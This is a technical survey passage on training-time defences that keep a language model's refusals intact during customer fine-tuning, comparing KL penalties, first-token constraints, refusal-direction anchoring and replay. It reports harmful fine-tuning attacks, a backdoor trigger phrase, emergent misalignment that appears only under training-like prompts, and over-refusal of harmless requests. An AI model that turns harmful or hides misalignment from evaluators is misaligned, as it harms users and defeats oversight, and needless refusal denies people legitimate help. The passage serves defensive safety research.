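KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x)).

It is zero when the two agree and, with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose the reference refuses a request for help with fraud with probability 0.95 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5. If the only options are refusing and complying, the divergence is

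0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.05) ≈ −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83 nats.

The divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. From the reference to the fine-tuned model, it is only 0.49 nats. But as the fine-tuned model's probability of refusing approaches zero, this divergence grows without limit, while the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference levels off at about 3 nats.

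KL penalties were already common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to write answers that score well with a reward model trained on human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracted β · KL from the reward. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The penalty also kept the answers varied, and in a task where people rated only style, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

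Training programs usually estimate this penalty from the answers the model samples. They take each token's log-probability under the model being trained and subtract its log-probability under the reference (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the fraud example, a complying answer contributes 2.30 and a refusal contributes −0.64, for an average of 0.83.

In ordinary fine-tuning there is no reward, so the provider adds the penalty to the loss on the customer's answers:

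L_task + λ KL(fine-tuned, reference).

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested this form against emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves. With LoRA, this needs no second model in memory, because switching off the adapter (the small added matrices) restores the reference model. Each training step runs the text through the model once with the adapter on and once with it off. A provider that trains all the weights must keep a separate copy of the reference model, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a seven-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight.

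Suppose the customer's data include a fraud request with a helpful answer. The task loss favours complying every time, while the penalty favours complying 5% of the time, as the reference model does. If training can set the probability for this one request freely, the model ends up complying 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1, 40% at λ = 1 and 11% at λ = 10. The same calculation applies to a harmless answer that the reference model would give only 5% of the time. As Kaczér and colleagues point out, the penalty does not distinguish between kinds of change, so it can also stop a model from learning a harmless task that requires very different behaviour.

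### Which prompts the penalty covers

An honest customer's data contain no fraud requests, so a penalty computed on those data never compares the two models on fraud. Drift might average 0.01 nats on insurance questions and 0.83 nats on fraud requests, but the loss would be the same as if the model still refused fraud requests. Adding a few harmful prompts to the comparison does little unless the provider gives them extra weight. If one prompt in a thousand is a fraud request, a drift of 0.83 nats on it adds less than 0.001 nats to the average.

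Some evidence suggests that drift on the new data indicates damage elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning and found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, whichever method was used. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, and calls it surprising because the measurement uses no data from the earlier tasks.

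*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27), and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Even a strong correlation would not guarantee that a penalty works. Runs that change the model a lot on the new task may also tend to change it a lot elsewhere, but a penalty that reduces drift on insurance questions may not reduce it on fraud requests. Drift on customer data is therefore a useful warning sign, but a provider still has to test the model on harmful requests to know whether refusals have survived.

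### Constraining the first tokens

A uniform penalty also treats every part of an answer alike, although safety training mainly changes the opening words. To hold the first five tokens in place in their 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues used a modified loss:

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(qₜ / pₜ)).

Here qₜ and pₜ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and reference models give to the t-th token of the training answer. σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets how tightly the loss constrains position t. The loss can be derived from reinforcement learning with a separate KL coefficient for each position.

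The gradient makes the effect easier to see. Each token contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (qₜ / pₜ)^βₜ).

At the start of training, the two models are identical and the multiplier is 1. Suppose training then raises the probability of a compliant opening token from 0.05 to 0.5. With β = 2, the multiplier falls to 0.02, so further training on that token has almost no effect. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89. The experiments used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Unlike a KL penalty, this loss only slows the increase in a training token's probability and never pushes it back down.

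The constraint worked on both models and against several kinds of harmful data. After constrained fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT answered 1.9% of harmful requests, compared with 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenters also tried a backdoor attack, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. When the phrase was present, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 10.9% of harmful requests with the constraint and 90.9% without it.

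The constraint had to be concentrated on the opening of the response to preserve safety while still letting the model learn. With β = 0.1 at every position, Llama-2 answered 86.2% of harmful requests after the harmful training. With β = 2 everywhere, it answered only 0.5%, but training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to 2.1%. With tighter limits on the first five tokens, its accuracy reached 37.4%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma lost no accuracy on the same task compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

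Part of the benefit came from warm-up, which means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it, in this case over ten steps. Qi and colleagues used it because the multiplier starts at 1, so the first few steps would otherwise be as damaging as in ordinary training. They also tested warm-up without the constraint. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss with warm-up |
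|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples that teach obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The constrained loss accounts for most of the safety gain on the harmful examples, but warm-up accounts for nearly all of it on the dialogue summaries. The experimenters' conclusion that most of the gain comes from the constrained loss therefore doesn't hold for the summaries. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data might get most of the protection from warm-up alone.

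The timing of the damage supports this. During fine-tuning on the summaries, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten gradient steps and only 25.5% after several hundred more. Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new data started directly with the answer. This mismatch produced large gradients at the positions where refusals begin.

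They do not present the constraint as a complete defence, and they expect that attackers could adapt to it. Its value also depends on safety behaviour staying concentrated at the start of the answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a newer study of code generation, found that openings still matter. In five models, harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The paper's defence, SafeHold, kept it at 0.34–0.77.

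How far into an answer a safeguard extends depends on how the developer trained it, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the model trained in stages suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. A constraint on five tokens would therefore leave more of the staged model's safety training unprotected.

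### Constraining a few words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, constrain particular words instead of positions. Their method, safety token regularisation, starts from the stock phrases that aligned models use to refuse, and takes common words from them: "I", "cannot" and "can't". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. At each position in the customer's data, the penalty is the squared difference between the reference model's logit for a chosen token and the fine-tuned model's:

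L_task + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓₜₖ(reference) − ℓₜₖ(fine-tuned))²,

where T is the length of the text, t a position in it and k one of the chosen tokens.

After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 23.7% of the time with ordinary LoRA, 2.9% with the penalty on "I", and 3.4% with the penalty on "cannot". After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 62.3% with ordinary LoRA and 0% with either penalty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bach and Tran extended the harmful training to 30 passes over the data because the model had stayed safe after five. It then gave harmful answers 47.3% of the time with ordinary LoRA and 4.0% with both words constrained. Training with the penalty therefore left the model safer than the original, which gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time.

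In a separate comparison, the penalty slightly raised the loss on held-out task data, from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81 depending on λ, and made each training step take about a third longer. In tests of commonsense reasoning, the penalty improved accuracy at high LoRA ranks, where ordinary LoRA had become unstable.

It is less clear why the method works. The probability of "I" can change even when its logit is held in place. A model that refuses with probability 0.95 has a refusing logit 2.94 higher than its complying one. If training raises the complying logit by 2.94 and leaves the refusing logit unchanged, the probability of refusal falls to 0.5 while the penalty stays at zero. Bach and Tran also found that randomly chosen tokens made the fine-tuned model safer, and they say the reason is uncertain.

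One possible explanation is that the penalty restricts the model's internal state more broadly. If LoRA leaves the output layer unchanged, each logit is the product of the last layer's activations and a fixed vector for that token. Holding any logit steady at every position therefore limits how those activations can change. If so, the method protects refusals mainly by restricting change in general, and the choice of refusal words matters less than the method's name suggests.

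Bach and Tran acknowledge that token constraints may not be enough on their own, and that their method ties the fine-tuned model to the original's safety behaviour, including its gaps. Setting λ is also difficult in practice. They chose it by validation, with larger values for high-risk datasets and smaller ones for benign data, but a provider often does not know which kind a customer has sent.

### Matching internal activations

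The remaining penalties compare activations directly. LDIFS, a method originally meant to stop models from forgetting concepts, compares the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. In the version used by Kaczér and colleagues, the penalty is

λ ‖x(fine-tuned) − x(reference)‖²,

where x joins together the residual-stream activations at every fifth layer and every token position. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that is about 25,000 numbers for each token. (Some unlearning methods use a similar distance for the opposite purpose, to push activations on dangerous texts away from their old values.)

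Learning without forgetting, a method from continual learning, originally trained a network to reproduce its old predictions on new data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to safety by penalising changes in the model's last hidden state h, the activations from which it computes the logits. The penalty is β times the average of ‖h(fine-tuned) − h(reference)‖² over the customer's data.

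If the output layer is unchanged, matching the last hidden state exactly also matches the predictions, so this method is close to an output penalty. LDIFS is stricter because it also penalises changes in the intermediate layers, even if the model still gives the same answer to, say, an insurance question. That makes sense if the intermediate layers also support refusals, but it can restrict harmless changes too. In the 138-run study by Cao and colleagues, activations changed a lot even in models that kept refusing.

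Neither method requires safety data, which is convenient for a provider that didn't do the original alignment. But both measure drift only on the customer's prompts, so like the KL penalty, they miss drift on other prompts. If a customer fine-tunes on insurance questions and the activations change only for fraud requests, the penalty is close to zero.

### Anchoring the refusal direction

A narrower penalty constrains only the part of the activations linked to refusing. To find this part, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the aligned model, average the last-token activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. Earlier work found that adding r to a model's activations makes the model refuse, and that removing the activations' component along r makes it comply.

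Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recalculated the direction during fine-tuning on about 17,000 reasoning problems and general conversations. It rotated away from its starting position in all three models they studied, most sharply in the first pass over the data. To limit this, their method ProCon records how far each activation in the customer's answers extends along the original direction, and penalises changes in that length:

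L_task + α Σ |r · x(fine-tuned) − r · x(reference)|,

with the sum taken over all layers and all tokens of the answer. An activation can change freely in any direction at right angles to r.

A strong constraint throughout training made the models safer but worse at the task. Du and colleagues therefore tried applying a strong penalty for the first few passes, then training without it. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the customer's data. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests across six test sets, four of which wrap the request in text meant to get round refusals.

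| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Light penalty throughout, with safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Strong penalty first, then none, with safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

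On the reasoning task, all the penalised versions scored at most about a point below ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3, the light penalty achieved little by itself, but with the safety examples the success rate fell from 62.7% to 12.5%. Du and colleagues explain that a customer's requests are nearly all harmless and lie on one side of the refusal direction, so on their own they only weakly constrain how the model treats harmful requests. The same explanation applies to the KL penalty.

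Some of this gain comes from training on refusals rather than from the penalty. On Llama-2, the safety examples without any penalty gave a success rate of 35.3%, while combining them with the penalty gave 12.9%, clearly better than either part alone. The pattern was similar when Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the data. The success rate fell from 67.1% to 56.0% with the light penalty alone, to 46.4% with the safety examples alone, and to 15.2% with the full method.

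Constraining only the early passes helped, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding about the first ten steps. Keeping a light penalty on afterwards made little consistent difference. But the early phase adds training time, and its best length varied from about four passes on the Llama models to about sixteen on Qwen2.

Du and colleagues argue that the drift of the refusal direction is one cause of the safety loss, because reducing the drift also reduced harmful answers. This is better evidence than a correlation, but they did not apply the same penalty along a random direction. That comparison is needed because almost any restriction on the activations might help somewhat, as Bach and Tran's result with random tokens suggests.

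*RefusalGuard* protects several directions at once, on the grounds that refusal depends on a small group of them. It builds on a form of fine-tuning that freezes all the weights and learns small edits to the activations. It penalises the squared length of each edit's component in the space spanned by the refusal directions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training on ten harmful examples with LoRA, and 0.85% after training on ten with RefusalGuard.

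The loss in task accuracy was larger than with ProCon. Accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0%, compared with 76.0% for LoRA, and Gemma-2-9B lost about ten points. The paper describes the loss as modest, but it could matter to someone who fine-tuned the model to improve its mathematics. The average harm score on AdvBench was 1.85, whereas a model that refused 99% of requests should score close to the minimum of 1, so some of the answers counted as refusals may have contained harmful material.

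Anchoring also assumes that the provider knows where in the network to look. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the refusal direction appears most clearly. The original direction may still be useful at the new layer. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on medical data, building it into the weights there reduced the success of one strong attack by almost 90%. But a penalty fixed to a single layer could miss the new location. ProCon avoids this by covering all layers, and it worked less well on all three models when Du and colleagues restricted it to the last layer.

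### Replaying stored safety prompts

The most direct way to preserve refusals is to compare the two models on harmful requests. Dark experience replay, another method from continual learning, does this with a small store of examples. In the version by Alssum and colleagues, each example contains an unsafe prompt, its refusal and the logits z that the aligned model produced before fine-tuning. Training alternates between the customer's data and the store, with the loss

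L_task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where f(x) are the current model's logits for a stored prompt x. If the model becomes more willing to help with a stored fraud request, the penalty rises immediately, even if the customer's data are entirely about insurance.

The stored logits give the model more information than it would get if the provider mixed the prompts and refusals into the training data, as Du and colleagues did. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes this argument for a closely related penalty, the KL divergence from the reference model measured on safety data. Training on a refusal rewards the model only for predicting its exact words, whereas the reference model's probabilities also show which other openings are acceptable.

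Training on refusals and penalising differences from the reference model also have different end points. Suppose the reference model opens a refusal with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sorry" 8% of the time. Training on a refusal that starts with "I" keeps pushing the 90% towards 100%. The penalty is smallest when the model matches the reference's 90% and 8%, so it doesn't push the model to refuse more than it did before. This matters because too much training on refusals can make a model reject harmless requests as well.

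Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so storing the logits for a 100-token refusal takes about 6.4 megabytes at two bytes per logit, and storing them for a thousand such refusals takes about 6.4 gigabytes. With LoRA, the provider can avoid storing them by switching off the adapter and recalculating the logits when it needs them.

The safety data is the harder requirement to meet. Alssum and colleagues found that dark experience replay worked best of the continual-learning methods they tried, but they assume that the provider did the alignment and still has the data it used. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model has to collect its own harmful prompts and have the aligned model answer them. As with EWC, the penalty then protects refusals on those prompts, and on other prompts only to the extent that the effect generalises.

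## Which constraints work when the provider runs the fine-tuning?

Penalties on weights, outputs and activations all reduced harmful answers in the experiments that introduced them. Those experiments used different models, data and tests, so a provider cannot rank the methods by comparing the published figures. Two studies compared several of the methods directly. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether they prevent emergent misalignment, and Alssum and colleagues tested whether they preserve refusals.

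### Preventing emergent misalignment

A customer's data can be harmful without looking harmful. Kaczér and colleagues used four datasets of this kind. One contained Python code with hidden security holes, and the other three gave subtly bad advice on law, medicine and security. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 5,400 examples from each dataset, using LoRA. Then they asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

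They compared the KL penalty and LDIFS, both calculated on the customer's data, with three methods that add no penalty:

- Preventive steering adds a vector for an "evil" persona to the model's activations during training. The vector already supplies the harmful tendency, so training has less reason to build it into the weights, and the provider removes the vector afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting uses words for the same purpose. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant, and the provider later drops the prompt.
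- Interleaving mixes ordinary instructions and good answers into the customer's data, in this case an extra 5%.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried choosing the interleaved examples. They ranked candidates by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

where ε stops examples with an unusually low loss from dominating. The top examples are answers that come naturally to an aligned model but not to a misaligned one. Many of them were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

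The results in the table are averages over the four datasets. Broad misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to the general questions, and narrow misalignment is the same share for new questions from the training domain.

| Method | Broad, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Narrow, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
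| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

On the legal data alone, the KL penalty cut broad misalignment in the smaller model from 25.29% to 2.21%, while with LDIFS it was 26.75%. Raising the LDIFS coefficient a hundredfold made almost no difference. The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to matter at any setting tried, so a stronger penalty on activations might still work.

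Kaczér and colleagues count high narrow misalignment in a method's favour, because it shows a customer can still teach the model something unusual. A provider might prefer a model that fails to learn bad legal advice. By that standard, the KL penalty and preventive steering deserve more credit than Kaczér and colleagues give them.

The paper's conclusion that selected interleaving works best overall also fits the smaller model better than the larger one. In the 32B model, interleaving 5% selected data left more broad misalignment than the KL penalty did, and only slightly less than interleaving random data. With 50% extra data, average misalignment fell to 0.3% for selected examples and 1.0% for random ones.

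Nearly all these scores come from single training runs. The paper gives two figures for the same KL setting on the legal data, 2.21% and 2.96%, so a gap of one percentage point between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. The scores also depend on the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the scores for the same answers. Kaczér and colleagues re-scored some of their models' answers with GPT-4o and found that the percentages changed but the ranking of methods stayed the same.

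### What customers could still learn

A provider also has honest customers whose tasks require unusual behaviour. To test whether the constraints block such tasks, Kaczér and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators. In the simplest version, plus and times swapped meanings, so that 4 + 2 equalled 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this version and 34% and 38% on two harder ones. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0% respectively. None of the other methods reduced accuracy much.

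The aligned model gives the new answer almost no probability, so learning it incurs a large KL penalty. Suppose that probability is one in a million and the penalty measures the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference. At λ = 0.1, the value used here, the task loss and the penalty would balance at a probability of about 70%. An answer that depends on several such tokens would often be wrong. But that alone would not produce a score of zero, so the penalty probably also slowed learning.

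The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy in a more realistic test, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy started at 0% and reached 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the penalty. In this task the model copies its answer from a passage, so the aligned model probably already gave the right words some probability. Preventive steering did better, averaging 48.9% over five runs compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues suggest it may have prevented overfitting, but are not sure.

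They also ran a small reinforcement learning test that rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for solving school mathematics problems, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 91% |
| With KL penalty, coefficient 0.1 | 88% |
| With KL penalty, coefficient 1.0 | 61% |
| With preventive steering, weak | 66% |
| With preventive steering, at the main experiments' strength | 38% |
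| With inoculation prompting | 91% |
| With 5% interleaved data | 91% |

Steering probably failed because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and here it had to write them with the evil vector switched on. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from the customer's dataset, so the vector can't change them. The test measured only how well the model learned mathematics, so it provides no evidence about which method prevents misalignment during reinforcement learning.

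### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Interleaving interfered least with learning, but it may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. This rose to 25.0% when they added a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. With the same prompt, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned even when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

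The 90% mixture is close to the one Kaczér and colleagues used, where about 95% of the examples were harmful. They varied the format of their general questions but did not add cues from training data such as the legal dataset, so they may have missed the same behaviour when they measured low scores for interleaving. Inoculation prompting has a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an "evil assistant" prompt, and it later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one asking it to be truth-seeking. They did not test the KL penalty or preventive steering, which may or may not share the weakness.

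*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. Interleaved answers that are much longer or shorter than the customer's could likewise make interleaving seem more effective than it is.

Stopping training earlier might avoid emergent misalignment without any penalty. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment grew as the training loss fell in most of their runs, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss. Both findings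 can be true if the last reductions in loss do little for the customer's task. A provider can check this by saving the model at several points during training and testing each version on the task and on general questions.

### Preserving refusals

Alssum and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Some of the harmless requests sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for three epochs on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python code. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard to assess its answers to harmful requests from three test sets.

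Among the methods compared, EWC and learning without forgetting replay no safety examples during fine-tuning. Dark experience replay matches the aligned model's stored logits on harmful prompts. Refresh learning trains on stored refusals and adds a small step of deliberate forgetting. MagMax merges the models after training, keeping the larger of the safety change and the task change for each weight.

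Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses stored safety examples to correct each training step. Let g be the gradient of the customer's loss and s the gradient of the loss on the stored refusals. If g · s is negative, a step that improves the task would weaken the refusals, so A-GEM replaces g with

g − (g · s / s · s) s.

For example, with g = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1), g · s is −2 and s · s is 2, so the corrected gradient is (2, 2). This is at right angles to s, so a small step along it barely changes the safety loss. Alssum and colleagues describe this as a formal guarantee that the safety loss will not rise, but it holds only for very small steps and only for the stored examples.

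Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on harmless data, followed by the score on the customer's task.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
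| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

EWC, which protects the weights that mattered for past refusals, did too little to preserve refusals during the mathematics training and cut the coding score by more than half. Its weak protection fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the important weights stay frozen. A-GEM arguably had the best balance on harmless data, since it preserved refusals nearly as well as replay and reduced performance on the customer's task less.

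Replay did better than the other methods once Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the customer's data harmful. For this test, they kept three of the methods and added Safe LoRA and two earlier defences that train on safety data, Lisa and SafeInstr. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
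| Safe LoRA | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Dark experience replay | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |

The figures for learning without forgetting are identical to those in the experiment on harmless data. Separate training runs are unlikely to match exactly on all three tasks, so one set may be an error. Either way, the method failed on mathematics once 20% of the data was harmful, with 55.6% of harmful requests succeeding. With dark experience replay, 3.5% succeeded when 20% of the data was harmful and 4.8% when 30% was.

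Replay has an advantage over A-GEM because replay's penalty can repair damage on later steps. A-GEM only blocks the part of a step that would raise the safety loss, so any damage it misses remains. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse of Learning without Forgetting to the difficulty of matching a reference model on examples very unlike its training data.

Replay also worked on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, which were tested only on mathematics. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. On Mistral, learning without forgetting lowered the mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while replay lowered it only to 48.2%.

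Three passes over the data may be too few to show how long the protection lasts. *Safety Anchor* (2026) trained models on mixtures of benign and harmful data for up to 50 passes and found that some existing defences failed by the fifth.

### When the model refuses too much

After the mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The rate was 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

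Replay can mean training on the stored answers or matching the aligned model's logits. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested these separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two released chat models on three tasks in succession, mixing in 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of difficult harmless requests refused.

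| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Training on stored answers | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Matching logits brought each model back close to its original behaviour, which for Mistral meant answering half of the harmful requests. The method worked well for Alssum and colleagues partly because they had just trained their model to refuse. A provider whose model starts out less safe has to train it on refusals to make it safer, and the model will then refuse some customers' harmless requests.

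Those customers might not notice during testing, because scores on the three tasks were nearly the same with and without replay. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer of the difficult harmless requests in the two task orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried, but it also answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful requests.

These results also weaken the case for anchoring the refusal direction. Mistral's refusal direction scored 0.98 after matching logits and 0.72 after training on stored answers, where 1 means no rotation, yet the model trained on stored answers was far safer. Staying close to the original model's refusal direction can be the wrong goal for a provider that wants to improve on that model.

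### Choosing a method and its strength

Kaczér and colleagues' results for the 7B model show how much the right KL coefficient depends on the data.

| λ | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
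| 1.0 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A coefficient of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment from the code model and hardly affected what it learned, but the same coefficient left most of the misalignment in the legal model. Interleaving was easier to tune because adding more selected data reduced broad misalignment further and barely changed learning of the narrow task.

A provider that sets a limit on the safety loss instead of a coefficient must still tune that limit. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits how far fine-tuning may raise the loss on safety data, and acknowledges that a limit tuned for one aligned model is probably too loose for another that starts with a lower loss. Safe LoRA's results are also sensitive to its threshold. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised it from 0.5 to 1.0 in one Mistral experiment, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 77.5%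 to 50.4%.

The extra computation is small by comparison. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that training on an example takes nine times as much computation as running the model on it once, so the extra run for a KL penalty adds about 11%. Interleaving 5% more data adds about 5%, and finding the vector for preventive steering takes less than one GPU-hour. Scoring 10,000 candidate examples for selected interleaving takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning jobs. Interleaving large amounts of data adds much more, though. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that if interleaved examples make up a third of the final dataset, the provider has to train on 50% more data.

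Replay needs few safety examples. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 for the mathematics task, and reducing this to 50 raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 2.3% to 3.5%. So a provider with a well-aligned model and some reliable refusals should probably start with replay, and include harmless requests among the stored examples. For a provider that has no safety examples, the KL penalty on customer data is a reasonable choice, as long as it tests whether the model can still learn customers' unusual tasks.

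### Training again without the penalty

The protection may not survive the next round of training. Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), which found that a KL penalty can keep misalignment within the domain of the training data, but that the misalignment spreads after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain and is more stable, so training moves towards it once the penalty is gone.

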